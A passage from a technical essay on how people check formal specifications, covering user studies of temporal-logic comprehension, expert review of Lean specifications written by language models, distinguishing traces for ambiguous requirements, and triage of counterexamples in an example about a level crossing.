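When Arm was designing new security features for its M-class processors, it had no finished processor or official tests to check the specification against. Test writers prefer to wait for a stable specification, but architects want tests while they are still changing it, which Reid calls a chicken-and-egg problem. He temporarily put the old memory-protection design back into the specification so that he could run the old tests, and he wrote his own tests for the new features. His tests tracked where secret data could end up, for example after an interrupt, and uncovered possible attacks that nobody had considered. Reid's proofs of rules from the manual don't require a processor either, but someone must first have written the rules down.

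An executable specification, which a computer can run, can also be written before the hardware is built. According to the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, researchers on CHERI, a project that adds memory protection to processors, ran their instruction definitions to work out the correct results of tests. This helps hardware designers find mistakes in a new chip, but the tests won't reveal a mistake copied from the specification.

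Recorded traffic contains only past requests. Amazon's recordings could not include requests for features that did not exist yet, and an attacker may look for a combination of policy and request that no customer has ever used. A fuzzer can try such combinations, but only those its generators can produce. Amazon's generators, for instance, were restricted to realistic internet addresses and service names.

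For physical systems, engineers should check both the specification and the domain assumptions against recordings. Differential testing of the A320's software against its specification would probably have shown no mismatch, even on the Warsaw flight. Comparing landing records with the assumption about the shock absorbers could have revealed the problem, but only if the records included a landing in which one side touched down long after the other. A pilot who knows which weather and runway conditions the records cover can say which kinds of landing are missing.

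## How well people judge a specification by reading it

Most of these methods eventually require someone to read a formula and judge whether it is right. A reviewer under DO-333 has to confirm that the formula is a conservative version of a sentence, and a team with no older system to compare against may have few other ways to check its formulas. Researchers often assume that people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. Only three cited social science to support the claim, and none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret a specification.

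### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public plus some members of formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and, in some cases, red opponents who never moved. Blue wins by fetching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding red. Next to the grid was a specification in *signal temporal logic*, a version of temporal logic with numerical limits and time intervals, which restricted the plans blue could follow. The participant chose one of three answers:

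- Valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins.
- Invalid, because no plan can meet the specification.
- Invalid, because some plan meets the specification and lets blue lose.

An invented example shows where the difficulty lies:

◇≤30 *flag* ∧ ◇≤30 *home* ∧ □≤30 *safe*

The specification requires blue to be at the flag and at home at some point within 30 steps, and to stay clear of red throughout. The obvious plan, fetching the flag and carrying it home, meets these conditions and wins. But if blue starts at home, it has already met the home condition, so it can also satisfy the specification by walking to the flag and staying there, which doesn't win. Readers who stop after finding the winning plan will wrongly answer "valid".

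Each participant judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned more for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33 percent, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

The specifications came as raw formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, and several wrote that it helped to have the symbols spelled out, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the only cause of errors. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, although Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications. All the specifications they tested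 were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

### Approval bias and overconfidence

Participants tended to err towards approval. On valid specifications, they gave more right answers than wrong ones, by 0.82 standard deviations. On specifications that allowed blue to lose, they gave more wrong answers than right ones, by 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. They also cite older psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort.

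Wrongly approving a specification is worse for safety than wrongly rejecting one, because the verifier will go on to prove the wrong property. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a specification, the team loses some time finding out that it was fine.

Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much, because participants' confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident, and seemed equally confident whether they were right or wrong, though the group was small. They tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28), and some of them did badly. Siu and colleagues wonder whether practice in breaking rules, which auditors and quality inspectors get, would help more than practice in constructing them.

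Older research found similar habits. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested people on Z, a specification language based on set theory, and found that their reasoning depended on the wording, including how much real-world content the expressions had. According to Siu and colleagues, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes reasoned about the real thing a symbol stood for instead of the formula itself. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. The tendency to reason about the real thing complicates the advice to give symbols meaningful names. A pilot needs the name *on_runway* to judge an assumption, but the name can also lead readers to assume facts about runways that the formula doesn't contain.

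### Making reviewers show their work

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares one researcher with the first study, tested whether making people work through examples would improve their performance. The 55 participants played a simpler game, in which blue has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

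A control group just answered, while two other groups first had to draw paths for blue. They needed one path that met the specification but lost to answer "invalid", or three that met it and won to answer "valid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification, while the other group got no feedback.

The control group scored 62 percent, the group without feedback 66 percent and the group with feedback 67 percent. The overall average was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The differences between groups were not significant, although drawing paths increased the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. With only 13 to 15 people per group after exclusions, the experiment was probably too small to detect an improvement of less than about 15 points. It also lasted a single session, whereas most evidence that such exercises help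 students comes from courses that last a semester or more.

The paths participants drew help explain the result. Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification, so many participants were studying irrelevant examples. One losing path is enough to prove a specification invalid, but three winning paths don't prove it valid. When a specification was invalid, participants who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the formula well enough to produce correct examples but concluded too much from them.

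One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues recommend testing whether people can learn to search for such cases, and whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who do this for a living, are better at it than formal-methods experts.

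Feedback also had limited benefit in a large study of hints for students learning to write specifications in Alloy, which Alcino Cunha of the University of Minho presented at the Dagstuhl seminar. Chechik and colleagues report that only hints that gave the precise location of an error improved the students' immediate performance, and that no hint improved what they remembered later.

### Is 65 percent better than 45 percent?

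The second study's higher score does not show that its participants read specifications better, because the two tasks were different.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from even guessing | 33 percent | 50 percent |
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| What blue has to do | Fetch the flag and return | Reach a goal |
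| Average score | 45 percent | 65 percent |

Scores can be corrected for guessing by assuming that people know a share *k* of the answers and guess evenly on the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability *g*, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Solving for *k* gives about 18 percent for the first study and 30 percent for the second, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The correction is rough because people in the first study leaned towards "valid" instead of guessing evenly.

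The remaining gap could have several causes. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who appeared to have given up, for instance because they spent less than a minute per question. Some participants in the first study may also have seen that a specification was invalid but picked the wrong reason, which would have counted as correct in the second study. On the other hand, the second study's specifications were longer. The second study also did not find approval bias, since people did not do significantly worse on invalid specifications. Because it offered only two answers and had a smaller sample, this result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it makes the size of the bias uncertain.

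In all of these studies, the participants, most of whom had no training, were wrong about a third of the time or more on toy problems with clear rules.

### Misreading a formula

To judge a specification, people must work out what it means and then decide whether that is enough. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied only the first step. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic and neither the speaker nor the audience caught it, and they wondered how common this was. They used a first round with 90 students to find promising questions, then tested three more groups on short formulas, mostly about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

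| Group | Errors putting a formula into English | Errors putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23 percent | 47 percent |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15 percent | 28 percent |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24 percent | 47 percent |

The researchers answered only a random selection of the questions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But in every group, people made roughly twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them.

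One formula that people misread uses the operator X, which means "in the next state":

□(*red* → (X ¬*red* ∧ X X *red*))

It says that whenever the red light is on, it is off one step later and on again two steps later. Several people translated this as "red blinks forever". Three sequences show the difference:

| Red light, step by step | Does the formula hold? | Does the light blink forever? |
|---|---|---|
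| on, off, on, off, and so on | Yes | Yes |
| off at every step | Yes | No |
| on, on, off, and so on | No, because the light is still on at the second step | No |

The second sequence satisfies the formula vacuously, since the light is never on. If this were the specification for a warning lamp, a reader who took it to mean "blinks forever" would approve a lamp that never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, in which people think of a sequence that fits and look no further. They think people might have avoided the error if they had also had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

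Students had even more trouble with "until". About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students who thought aloud missed that *p* U *q* requires *q* to happen eventually. Others believed that *p* has to stop when *q* begins, which the operator doesn't require.

Perhaps the most worrying mistake for reviewers is overlooking a missing "always". The formula *red* → X X X *red* requires only that if the red light is on at the start, it is on three steps later. Even some researchers read it as a rule that holds at every moment. People tended to leave such operators out when writing formulas and to add them when reading. A writer who forgets the □ in □(*moving* → *locked*) may therefore hand the formula to a colleague who reads it as though the □ were there. Neither will notice that the formula now constrains the doors only at the moment the controller starts up, when the train is probably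 standing still.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions that asked people whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. Participants did better than in capture the flag, as one would expect, since they had training and judged one sequence at a time. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, which involved sequences that violated the formula.

### Formulas that are easier to read

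If people misread formulas, it makes sense to write clearer ones. Shahar Maoz told the Dagstuhl seminar about experiments he had run with Ilia Shevrin on Boolean formulas, which combine facts with "and", "or" and "not" but say nothing about time. They chose 59 representative formulas and measured how quickly and accurately 181 participants answered questions about them. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. For example, these two formulas mean the same thing:

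¬(¬*stopped* ∧ ¬*locked*)

*stopped* ∨ *locked*

The first has four operators, three of them negations. The second has one operator and can be read directly as "the train is stopped or the doors are locked." Maoz and Shevrin used their results to calculate a score for how hard a formula is to read, and wrote a program that rewrites formulas to lower the score. According to Chechik and colleagues, a second experiment with 57 participants provided strong evidence that the rewritten formulas are easier to understand. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (2024) reports a consistent result from an experiment with 205 professional developers, who generally needed more time for expressions with more negations and had particular trouble with double negations.

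Such rewriting takes little effort, because a tool can prove that the new formula is equivalent to the old one. It helps people understand what a formula means, but it's less clear whether it helps them notice what's missing, given that plain English didn't improve accuracy in capture the flag. The results also may not apply to temporal operators. Maoz has set up an online study of aids for reading temporal formulas, in which Tel Aviv University invites people with a background in formal methods to answer nine questions.

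### An expert reads 300 specifications

Careful reading by an expert can find errors that other methods miss. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write Lean specifications for thousands of programming exercises. Each specification has a precondition and states the condition for a correct output twice, once in a *declarative* version that uses whatever terms are clearest and once in an *executable* version that Lean can run on test cases.

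One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, read 300 of these specifications. All 300 had already passed their tests and an automatic review by language models. The reviewer compared each part with the exercise's English description, following a list of questions and without help from any model. A suspected error counted only if the reviewer supplied a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file that passed the tests.

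Separately, the team tried to prove for each exercise that the two versions of the output condition agree. Together, review and proof attempts found 14 specification errors. Review alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three.

For the nine errors that only the review found, the team had already proved the theorem. This is possible because the theorem doesn't mention the exercise. If D is the declarative version and E the executable one, it says:

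for every valid input *x* and every output *y*, D(*x*, *y*) ↔ E(*x*, *y*)

Suppose an exercise asks for the second-highest score and counts equal scores once, so that the answer for 90, 90 and 70 is 70. A language model overlooks the rule about ties, and D requires the second item in the list sorted from highest to lowest. E is a faithful translation of D, so both accept 90 and reject 70. Because they agree, the theorem is true. Tests could reveal the mistake only if one of them included a tie for first place. A person who compares D with the description might notice that the rule is missing.

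The two errors that the reviewer missed were of a kind that is hard to see. One involved a formula of this form, where *n* is the length of a list:

for all *i*, *i* < *n* → A ↔ B

Lean groups the symbols as (*i* < *n* → A) ↔ B, although they look as though they require A and B to agree at every position in the list. For a position beyond the end of the list, *i* < *n* is false, which makes the part in brackets true, so B has to be true there too. The specification therefore rejected every output. In the other case, the executable version compared distances using a type of number that one cannot reason about in Lean's logic, so nobody could prove or disprove the theorem.

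The study doesn't give an accuracy rate for the reviewer, because nobody knows how many errors remain. The best evidence is that the reviewer caught three of the five errors that proof attempts exposed, but this is a tiny sample of one kind of error. The review also led to changes in the specifications of six easy exercises, about six of medium difficulty and one hard one. Hard exercises may have had better specifications, or their errors may have been harder to spot.

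In a second review, two people examined 100 specifications written by the team's own trained models and found ten errors, each a missing condition on the input. Both people read 20 of the specifications, and they agreed on all 20, including two with errors. They probably agreed partly because they had to give a concrete input for every error, which leaves less room for opinion.

### Who should read, in what form, and what approval is worth

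The evidence suggests that readers with years of practice in the notation judge specifications better than people who have just taken a course. It provides very little information about domain experts, because none of these experiments had people such as pilots or pharmacists judge a specification from their own field. Capture the flag has no domain experts, and its rules fit on one page, so participants needed no prior knowledge of the game. Until someone runs an experiment with domain experts, it seems sensible to make the formal-methods engineer responsible for whether the formula means the same as the sentence it formalises, and the domain expert responsible for whether that sentence is right.

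The reader should have the original sentence and a formula with as few negations as possible and with brackets even where the language doesn't need them. A plain English version is worth adding because people prefer it, but the team shouldn't count on it to help readers catch more errors.

The wording of the task may matter more than the format. Asking "Is this correct?" encourages the reader to find one case that works. It is better to ask for a behaviour that meets the specification but would be unacceptable. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that the reader cannot simply say yes. Neither idea has much direct evidence yet, though judging example behaviours is easier than judging all behaviours at once.

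The value of an approval depends on how good the specifications were to begin with. Imagine 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are wrong, and four ways of reviewing them:

| Reviewer | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 10 percent |
| Approves 80 percent of right ones and 70 percent of wrong ones (invented figures for approval bias) | 720 | 70 | 9 percent |
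| Judges 65 percent correctly, whether right or wrong (the average in Hurley and colleagues) | 585 | 35 | 6 percent |
| Catches 60 percent of wrong ones and rejects no right ones (loosely based on the Lean expert) | 900 | 40 | 4 percent |

The reviewer with a strong approval bias rejects 210 specifications and barely lowers the share of errors among the rest. The third reviewer nearly halves that share but also rejects 315 correct specifications, which someone then has to recheck. A second reader would help, but less than if readers' mistakes were independent, because people tend to make the same mistakes with "until" and missing "always" operators.

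A rejection that comes with a concrete input is strong evidence, since anyone can check it. An approval has no such input to check, and the reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute. The record of an approval should therefore list the failures the reviewer looked for and the inputs they tried, so that the next reader can try different ones.

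## Showing experts behaviour instead of formulas

Judging one sequence of events is easier than judging a formula that covers every sequence, and a pilot or process engineer often knows from experience whether a sequence would be acceptable. Several methods therefore show experts only concrete behaviour, while software works out what their judgements imply for the specification.

### One sentence with three readings

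A requirement for a pressure tank might read, "When pressure exceeds the limit, the valve opens within 5 seconds." An engineer could formalise it in at least three ways. In the formulas below, *high* means the pressure is above the limit, *rise* means it has just crossed the limit, *high5* means it has been above the limit for the past 5 seconds, and *open* means the valve is open.

| Reading | In words | Formula |
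|---|---|---|
| A | At every moment of high pressure, an opening follows within 5 seconds | □(*high* → ◇≤5 *open*) |
| B | An opening follows within 5 seconds of each rise above the limit | □(*rise* → ◇≤5 *open*) |
| C | The valve is open whenever pressure has been high for 5 seconds | □(*high5* → *open*) |

Software can find out which reading the expert wants by showing *distinguishing traces*. A distinguishing trace is a sequence of events that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. Two are enough here:

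| Trace | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure is high for 2 seconds and the valve never opens | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| 2. Pressure is high for 20 seconds and the valve is open only from second 3 to second 4 | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |

In trace 1, A and B require the valve to open even though the pressure soon drops by itself. C does not, because the pressure never stays high for 5 seconds. In trace 2, the valve opens at second 3, which satisfies B until the next rise in pressure. The trace violates A once the valve has closed, because the pressure is still high and the valve does not open again. It also violates C from second 5.

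The software first shows the engineer trace 1. If the engineer accepts it, only C is left. If the engineer rejects it, the software shows trace 2, and accepting that trace leaves B while rejecting it leaves A. The engineer doesn't need to know any logic, but has to know whether a two-second spike is harmless and whether a one-second opening relieves the tank.

Requirements are often ambiguous. *DeepSTL* (2021), an article about translating English into temporal logic, classifies 41 of 130 requirements from the literature as ambiguous. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) identifies sentences with "if" or "when" as a source of ambiguity, including about timing.

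### How software finds the traces

To tell A from B, the software asks a solver for a trace that satisfies this formula:

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

A distinguishing trace is one that exactly one of the two readings, A and B, allows. A solver can find one by treating time as a row of steps, say one per second, with two unknowns in each: whether the pressure is high and whether the valve is open. It then looks for values that satisfy exactly one reading. A model checker can also find one, by checking whether A and B always agree in a model that allows any sequence of pressure and valve states. If they don't, the counterexample it returns is a distinguishing trace.

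The first half of the formula has no solution here, because a rise is a moment of high pressure and B therefore allows every trace that A allows. So the solver returns a trace that B allows and A forbids, such as trace 2. If neither half had a solution, the two formulas would mean the same thing and nobody would have to choose between them.

Each answer from the expert is yes or no, so *k* answers can come out in at most 2^*k* ways. If there are more than 2^*k* candidates, at least two must lead to the same answers, and those answers can't tell them apart. This is true even if the software chooses each trace based on earlier answers. One answer can't always decide between three readings of the valve sentence, but two answers could decide between as many as four.

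Getting close to this limit requires traces that each split the remaining candidates roughly in half, which isn't always possible. Suppose the sentence said only that the valve opens "soon" after a rise, and there are eight candidates, from "within 1 second" to "within 8 seconds". A trace in which the valve first opens 5 seconds after the rise satisfies four of them and violates the other four, so either answer halves the list, and two more traces are enough to identify the right candidate. If the candidates are instead "exactly 1 second" to "exactly 8 seconds", a trace with a rise satisfies at most one. Each "no" then removes a single candidate, and the expert may have to give seven answers, so it would be quicker to ask for the number directly.

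### From editing fragments to judging traces

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of these tools, still required users to read formulas. It uses a language model to translate an English sentence into temporal logic and list which phrase produced which fragment of the formula. The user corrects a fragment, and the model translates the sentence again.

Five experts supplied 36 sentences they expected to be difficult, along with the formulas they had in mind. The model got 16 right at first, and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever *a* holds, *b* must hold in the next two steps." Its author meant that *b* holds in the same step as *a* or in the next one. The model's formula required *b* to hold exactly two steps later, and other readers might think *b* must hold in both of the next two steps.

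Cosler and colleagues describe correcting fragments as much easier than rewriting a formula, but they didn't test this with users. The experts in their study supplied the sentences, and whoever made the corrections could check them against the intended formulas. A user with a new requirement has no formula to check against. A trace could have helped with the example above. If *a* and *b* both hold in the first step and *b* never holds again, the author's formula allows the trace and the model's forbids it, so the author could have settled the question by judging the trace, without reading either formula.

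Two of the researchers, Daniel Mendoza and Caroline Trippel, later worked with colleagues at NASA on a tool called ARTEMIS, which does ask about traces. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, describe these steps:

1. A language model breaks the sentence into pieces and proposes several versions of each piece in structured English, such as FRETish.
2. The user confirms that the pieces neither lose nor add information.
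3. For each piece, the tool shows traces one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects them.
4. After each answer, the tool discards the versions that disagree with it. It moves on when no trace can separate the versions that are left.

One of their examples is a Lockheed Martin autopilot requirement that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. The word "latch" doesn't specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts, and the language model generated nine versions of this part of the requirement. In the example, three answers are enough to find the right version. By the argument above, three answers can't always separate nine candidates, so at least one of the other versions would have taken four or more.

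The traces for this piece show only whether the autopilot is pulling up, and leave out the sensors and failures. A simplified version of one full candidate explains why this can work:

□(*limit* ∧ ¬*fail* → X *pullup*)

One requirement is that whenever the sensors exceed their limits and nothing has failed, the pull-up happens in the next step. If the limits are exceeded only in the first step and nothing ever fails, the formula reduces to X *pullup*, where X means "in the next step". The tool can hold those circumstances fixed so that experts judge only the pull-up. It checks that suitable circumstances exist, so that an answer about this smaller formula also applies to the full requirement. The resulting traces averaged 3.3 variables and 3.1 steps.

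ARTEMIS looks for a trace that splits many candidates as evenly as possible between those that allow it and those that forbid it. Trying every combination of allowing and forbidding would take too long, so it first works out which candidates imply or exclude one another. For the eight deadlines from 1 to 8 seconds, this cuts the 256 combinations to nine, because a trace that meets one deadline also meets every later one.

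Mendoza and colleagues tested the tool on 218 requirements from five collections, including some for a medical ventilator and for robots in the nuclear industry. For three of the collections, domain experts listed as many reasonable readings as they could, including 64 for one ventilator requirement.

ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates two at a time, needed up to 93. On average, LTLTalk needed about 1.7 times as many traces. Eleven is close to the best possible, because some requirements had up to 1,000 candidates, and no method can guarantee finding the right one among that many with fewer than ten answers. Generating the traces took 19 seconds on average, but 41 minutes in the slowest case.

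In this comparison, a program replaced the human user and answered every question according to a formula that an expert had approved, so there were no mistakes from misread traces or fatigue. The figures are good evidence of how many questions the tool has to ask, but not of how well a clinician or pilot would answer them.

### Letting experts run the model

If a team has built a model of the whole system, a domain expert can explore it through *animation*, which means running the model step by step. ProB, a tool from Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, displays the current state and the events that can happen next. The user picks an event and sees the new state. Engineers can link the model to a drawing, so that an expert can click on a picture of a switch and see how the lamps change. ProB can also record a trace and replay it. *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition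 Systems with ProB* (Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues, 2026) reports recent work to make replay more reliable.

Experts may not want to install such a tool or learn to use it. *Generating interactive documents for domain-specific validation of formal models* (Vu, Happe and Leuschel, 2024) presents two alternatives. One turns a recorded trace into a web page that an engineer can email to the expert. The other puts the model itself on the page, so the expert can try different events, comment on individual steps and send the trace back. The second works only for models that use a limited part of the modelling language.

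One example is a car's lighting system, in which the hazard lights must override "tip-blinking", the few flashes a driver gets by briefly tapping the indicator lever. An expert can tap the lever, press the hazard button while the right indicators are flashing, and see whether both sides flash. The expert can then try the reverse order, which an engineer's recorded trace may not have covered. In another example, a hydraulics expert records the retraction of an aircraft's landing gear while looking at valves and cylinders. A colleague can replay the same trace as a picture of wheels and doors.

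Experts can also start checking a model before it is complete. Vu and colleagues describe a lift model in which engineers add the doors after the movement, and the buttons after that, so someone who knows lifts can check the movement before the other parts exist.

The approval of an animation can become outdated when somebody changes the model. Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021), in *Validation Obligations*, propose treating such checks more like proofs. In the modelling methods they use, a *proof obligation* is a formula that the team has to prove to show that the model is consistent. A *validation obligation* is a check that the model meets a stakeholder's requirement, and the team has to keep it satisfied as the model grows. *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022), a project report on the idea, breaks an obligation down into tasks, each with a name, the model it applies to, a technique and its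 parameters. If the tank engineer accepted trace 1, the task might look like this:

SPIKE / valve model / trace replay: pressure rises, 2 seconds pass, pressure falls ⟨valve is closed⟩

The tool replays the events and then checks the condition in brackets. If a later version of the model opens the valve during a short spike, the replay fails and the team learns that it has changed behaviour the engineer approved. The team can also store rejected traces as behaviour the model must never allow. Other tasks still need a person. A program can replay the blinking of a car's lamps, for example, but someone may have to watch them to judge whether they blink as intended.

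There is little evidence on how much animation helps. Mashkoor and colleagues tried their approach on a document that defines a new European train-control scheme and found around 40 issues, some of which led to changes in the document. They considered the pictures extremely useful for helping railway experts understand and correct the problems. But they had no comparison group and left controlled experiments for future work. The engineers might have found many of the same issues just by writing the model. The 2024 article on web pages measures how fast the pages run, not whether experts find more errors with them.

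The closest thing to a test with users is less encouraging. Chechik and colleagues report that some hints didn't help Alcino Cunha's Alloy students, including a picture of a counterexample to the student's formula. However, the students had to repair a formula after seeing the picture, which is harder than judging whether the behaviour it shows is acceptable.

### When the answers mislead

Distinguishing traces can identify the right reading only if it is among the candidates. For 31 of the 218 requirements in the ARTEMIS study, the language model produced no plausible candidate in 1,000 attempts. Before counting the traces, the researchers added formulas written by experts, which a team with a new requirement couldn't do. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and current models would probably miss fewer.

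Suppose the tank engineer has a fourth reading in mind, in which the valve must have opened at least once since the rise if pressure stays high for 5 seconds. This reading allows both traces. After a "yes" to trace 1, the software would settle on C and stop. If it also asked about trace 2, the engineer would say yes again, which contradicts C and shows that none of the three readings is right. It is therefore worth asking a question or two more than the software needs to choose among the three.

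Distinguishing traces show only behaviour that the candidates disagree about, so adding more of them won't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. A, B and C all allow the valve to stay open permanently, which would make the tank useless. The engineer may have meant that the valve opens only when the pressure is high. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* cites a proposal to read every conditional requirement this way, as "if and only if". The team should therefore also show the engineer some behaviour that every remaining candidate allows, including extreme cases such as a valve that never closes.

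A wrong answer permanently removes the right candidate. If an expert judges each trace correctly 95 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of judging every trace correctly is about 90 percent for two traces but only about 57 percent (0.95^11) for 11. Experts may do worse on solver-generated traces, because these often combine events in ways that nobody has seen. Letting experts answer "I don't know" would help, since the trace may show a case that nobody has decided how to handle.

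An expert may also reject a trace for the wrong reason. A solver might produce a trace in which the pressure crosses the limit every second, and an engineer who knows that a large tank can't do this may reject it. The software would then discard candidate specifications that allow the behaviour, although the engineer meant only that it won't happen. Engineers can avoid such traces by giving the solver the relevant domain assumptions, but then the choice between candidates also depends on those assumptions.

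Showing too little of the situation can be just as misleading. For example, whether an A320's thrust reversers may unlock when only one shock absorber is compressed depends on whether the aircraft is rolling along the runway or about to bounce. A pilot can't tell these cases apart from a trace that shows only the switches, so the trace should also show where the aircraft is.

Finally, an expert sees very few of the possible traces. With two yes-or-no variables and 20 steps, there are 2^40, about a trillion. A few answers can be enough to choose between known candidates, but an accepted animation shows only that the model can behave acceptably in that one case. ARTEMIS also limited its traces to 20 steps. If each step is a second, a trace is too short to distinguish a 30-second deadline from a 40-second one, and the tool could treat the two as equivalent. The team would have to allow longer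 traces or ask the expert about the deadline directly.

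## Reviewing a counterexample with a domain expert

When verification fails, the verifier returns a trace that ends in a violation, but not the reason for it. The system may have a real fault, or the trace may contain an event that cannot occur, the property may forbid something harmless, or the model may describe the system wrongly. Engineers who guess wrong may repair a system that works or dismiss a fault that could kill someone.

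### Three questions

Three yes-or-no questions are enough to tell these cases apart. The team asks them in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Who can answer | If the answer is no | What the team does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Given the inputs in the trace, does the real system respond as the trace shows? | An engineer, by running the system or a simulator | Error in the model | Corrects the model and repeats earlier proofs that used it |
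| 2. Would the outcome be unacceptable? | The domain expert | Wrong property | Rewrites the property and checks that it still rejects bad behaviour |
| 3. Can these inputs occur? | The domain expert, with evidence | Impossible event | Adds an assumption to the register, with its evidence and owner |

If all three answers are yes, the fault is real. The team changes the system and keeps the trace as a test.

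The first question comes first because an engineer can often answer it without the expert. It makes sense to ask whether the outcome is harmful before asking whether it can occur, because every assumption has to stay true for as long as the system is in use. If the outcome is harmless, the team can correct the property instead of adding an assumption. If the expert doesn't know whether an event can occur, the team should treat it as possible until someone finds evidence that it isn't.

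The engineer also has to prepare the trace. Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, describes more than a decade of checking instrumentation and control systems for Finnish nuclear plants. The tool used there replays a counterexample as an animated diagram, but the diagram doesn't draw attention to where or why the violation occurs, and a trace can have tens of steps. An experimental version colours the parts of the property at each step and highlights the variables that matter most. In one case, the analyst also changed the counterexample into a more probable scenario before presenting it. This makes an expert less likely to dismiss a realistic problem because it comes in a bizarre form. (For image classifiers, a counterexample is a slightly altered picture, which calls for a different kind of review.)

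### A level crossing

Imagine a level crossing with a sensor 1,000 metres up the line. When a train passes the sensor, the controller starts to lower the barrier, which takes 20 seconds. The specification requires the barrier to be down whenever a vehicle is on the crossing:

□(*vehicle* → *down*)

In the first counterexample, a train passes the sensor at 55 metres per second. It reaches the crossing after 1,000/55 = 18.2 seconds, while the barrier is still moving. The controller responds as the trace shows, and the outcome is clearly unacceptable, so the team only needs to find out whether a train can go that fast. The signalling engineer says the limit on this line is 44 metres per second. At that speed a train takes 22.7 seconds, with 2.7 seconds to spare. The team adds the assumption that no train exceeds 44 metres per second between the sensor and the crossing.

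The solver's figure of 55 is arbitrary. Any train faster than 1,000/20 = 50 metres per second reaches the crossing before the barrier is down, so the engineer needs evidence that no train exceeds 50. The speed limit alone is weak evidence, because drivers sometimes break it. Speed recordings from this stretch would help, as would onboard equipment that brakes speeding trains, if every train on the line has it. The owner of the assumption also needs to hear about any plan to raise the limit.

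The dismissal also depends on the barrier's speed. If frost slows the barrier to 23 seconds, a train at the speed limit covers 1,012 metres in that time and arrives first. No counterexample will show this if the model fixes the time at exactly 20 seconds, but a maintenance engineer could time the barrier on a cold morning.

With the speed assumption in place, the verifier returns a second counterexample. A crew puts a maintenance vehicle on the track 300 metres from the crossing and drives it towards the crossing at 10 metres per second. The vehicle arrives 30 seconds later while the barrier is still up, because it never passed the sensor. The signalling engineer confirms that crews do put vehicles on the track there, so the fault is real. Without that confirmation, the team might have dismissed this trace too, since trains do not normally appear in the middle of a line.

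Detecting vehicles along the whole stretch would help, but not enough. A vehicle that starts 100 metres away at the same speed arrives after 10 seconds, when the barrier is only halfway down. The railway could instead require crews to have the barrier lowered before they move. That rule is easy to introduce, but it replaces the fault with an assumption that crews always follow the rule, which also needs evidence.

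The verifier could find this fault only because the model allows vehicles to appear anywhere on the line. A modeller could easily have made every vehicle enter beyond the sensor, and then the proof would have succeeded.

The other two verdicts could arise at the same crossing. Suppose a trace shows the maintenance vehicle crossing with the barrier up while the road is closed for resurfacing. Nobody is in danger, so the property is too strict and needs an exception for a closed road. The expert then has to say what counts as closed, because a warning sign that drivers can go around may not be enough. In another trace, the barrier starts to move ten seconds after a train passes the sensor. An engineer runs the real controller, and it responds within a tenth of a second. The modeller had typed 10 instead of 0.1, so the team corrects the model and doesn't need to consult the signalling engineer.

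### How assumptions hide faults

The wording of an assumption can decide whether the next fault ever comes to light. After the first counterexample, an engineer in a hurry might have written down exactly what the proof needs:

whenever a vehicle reaches the crossing, it passed the sensor at least 20 seconds earlier

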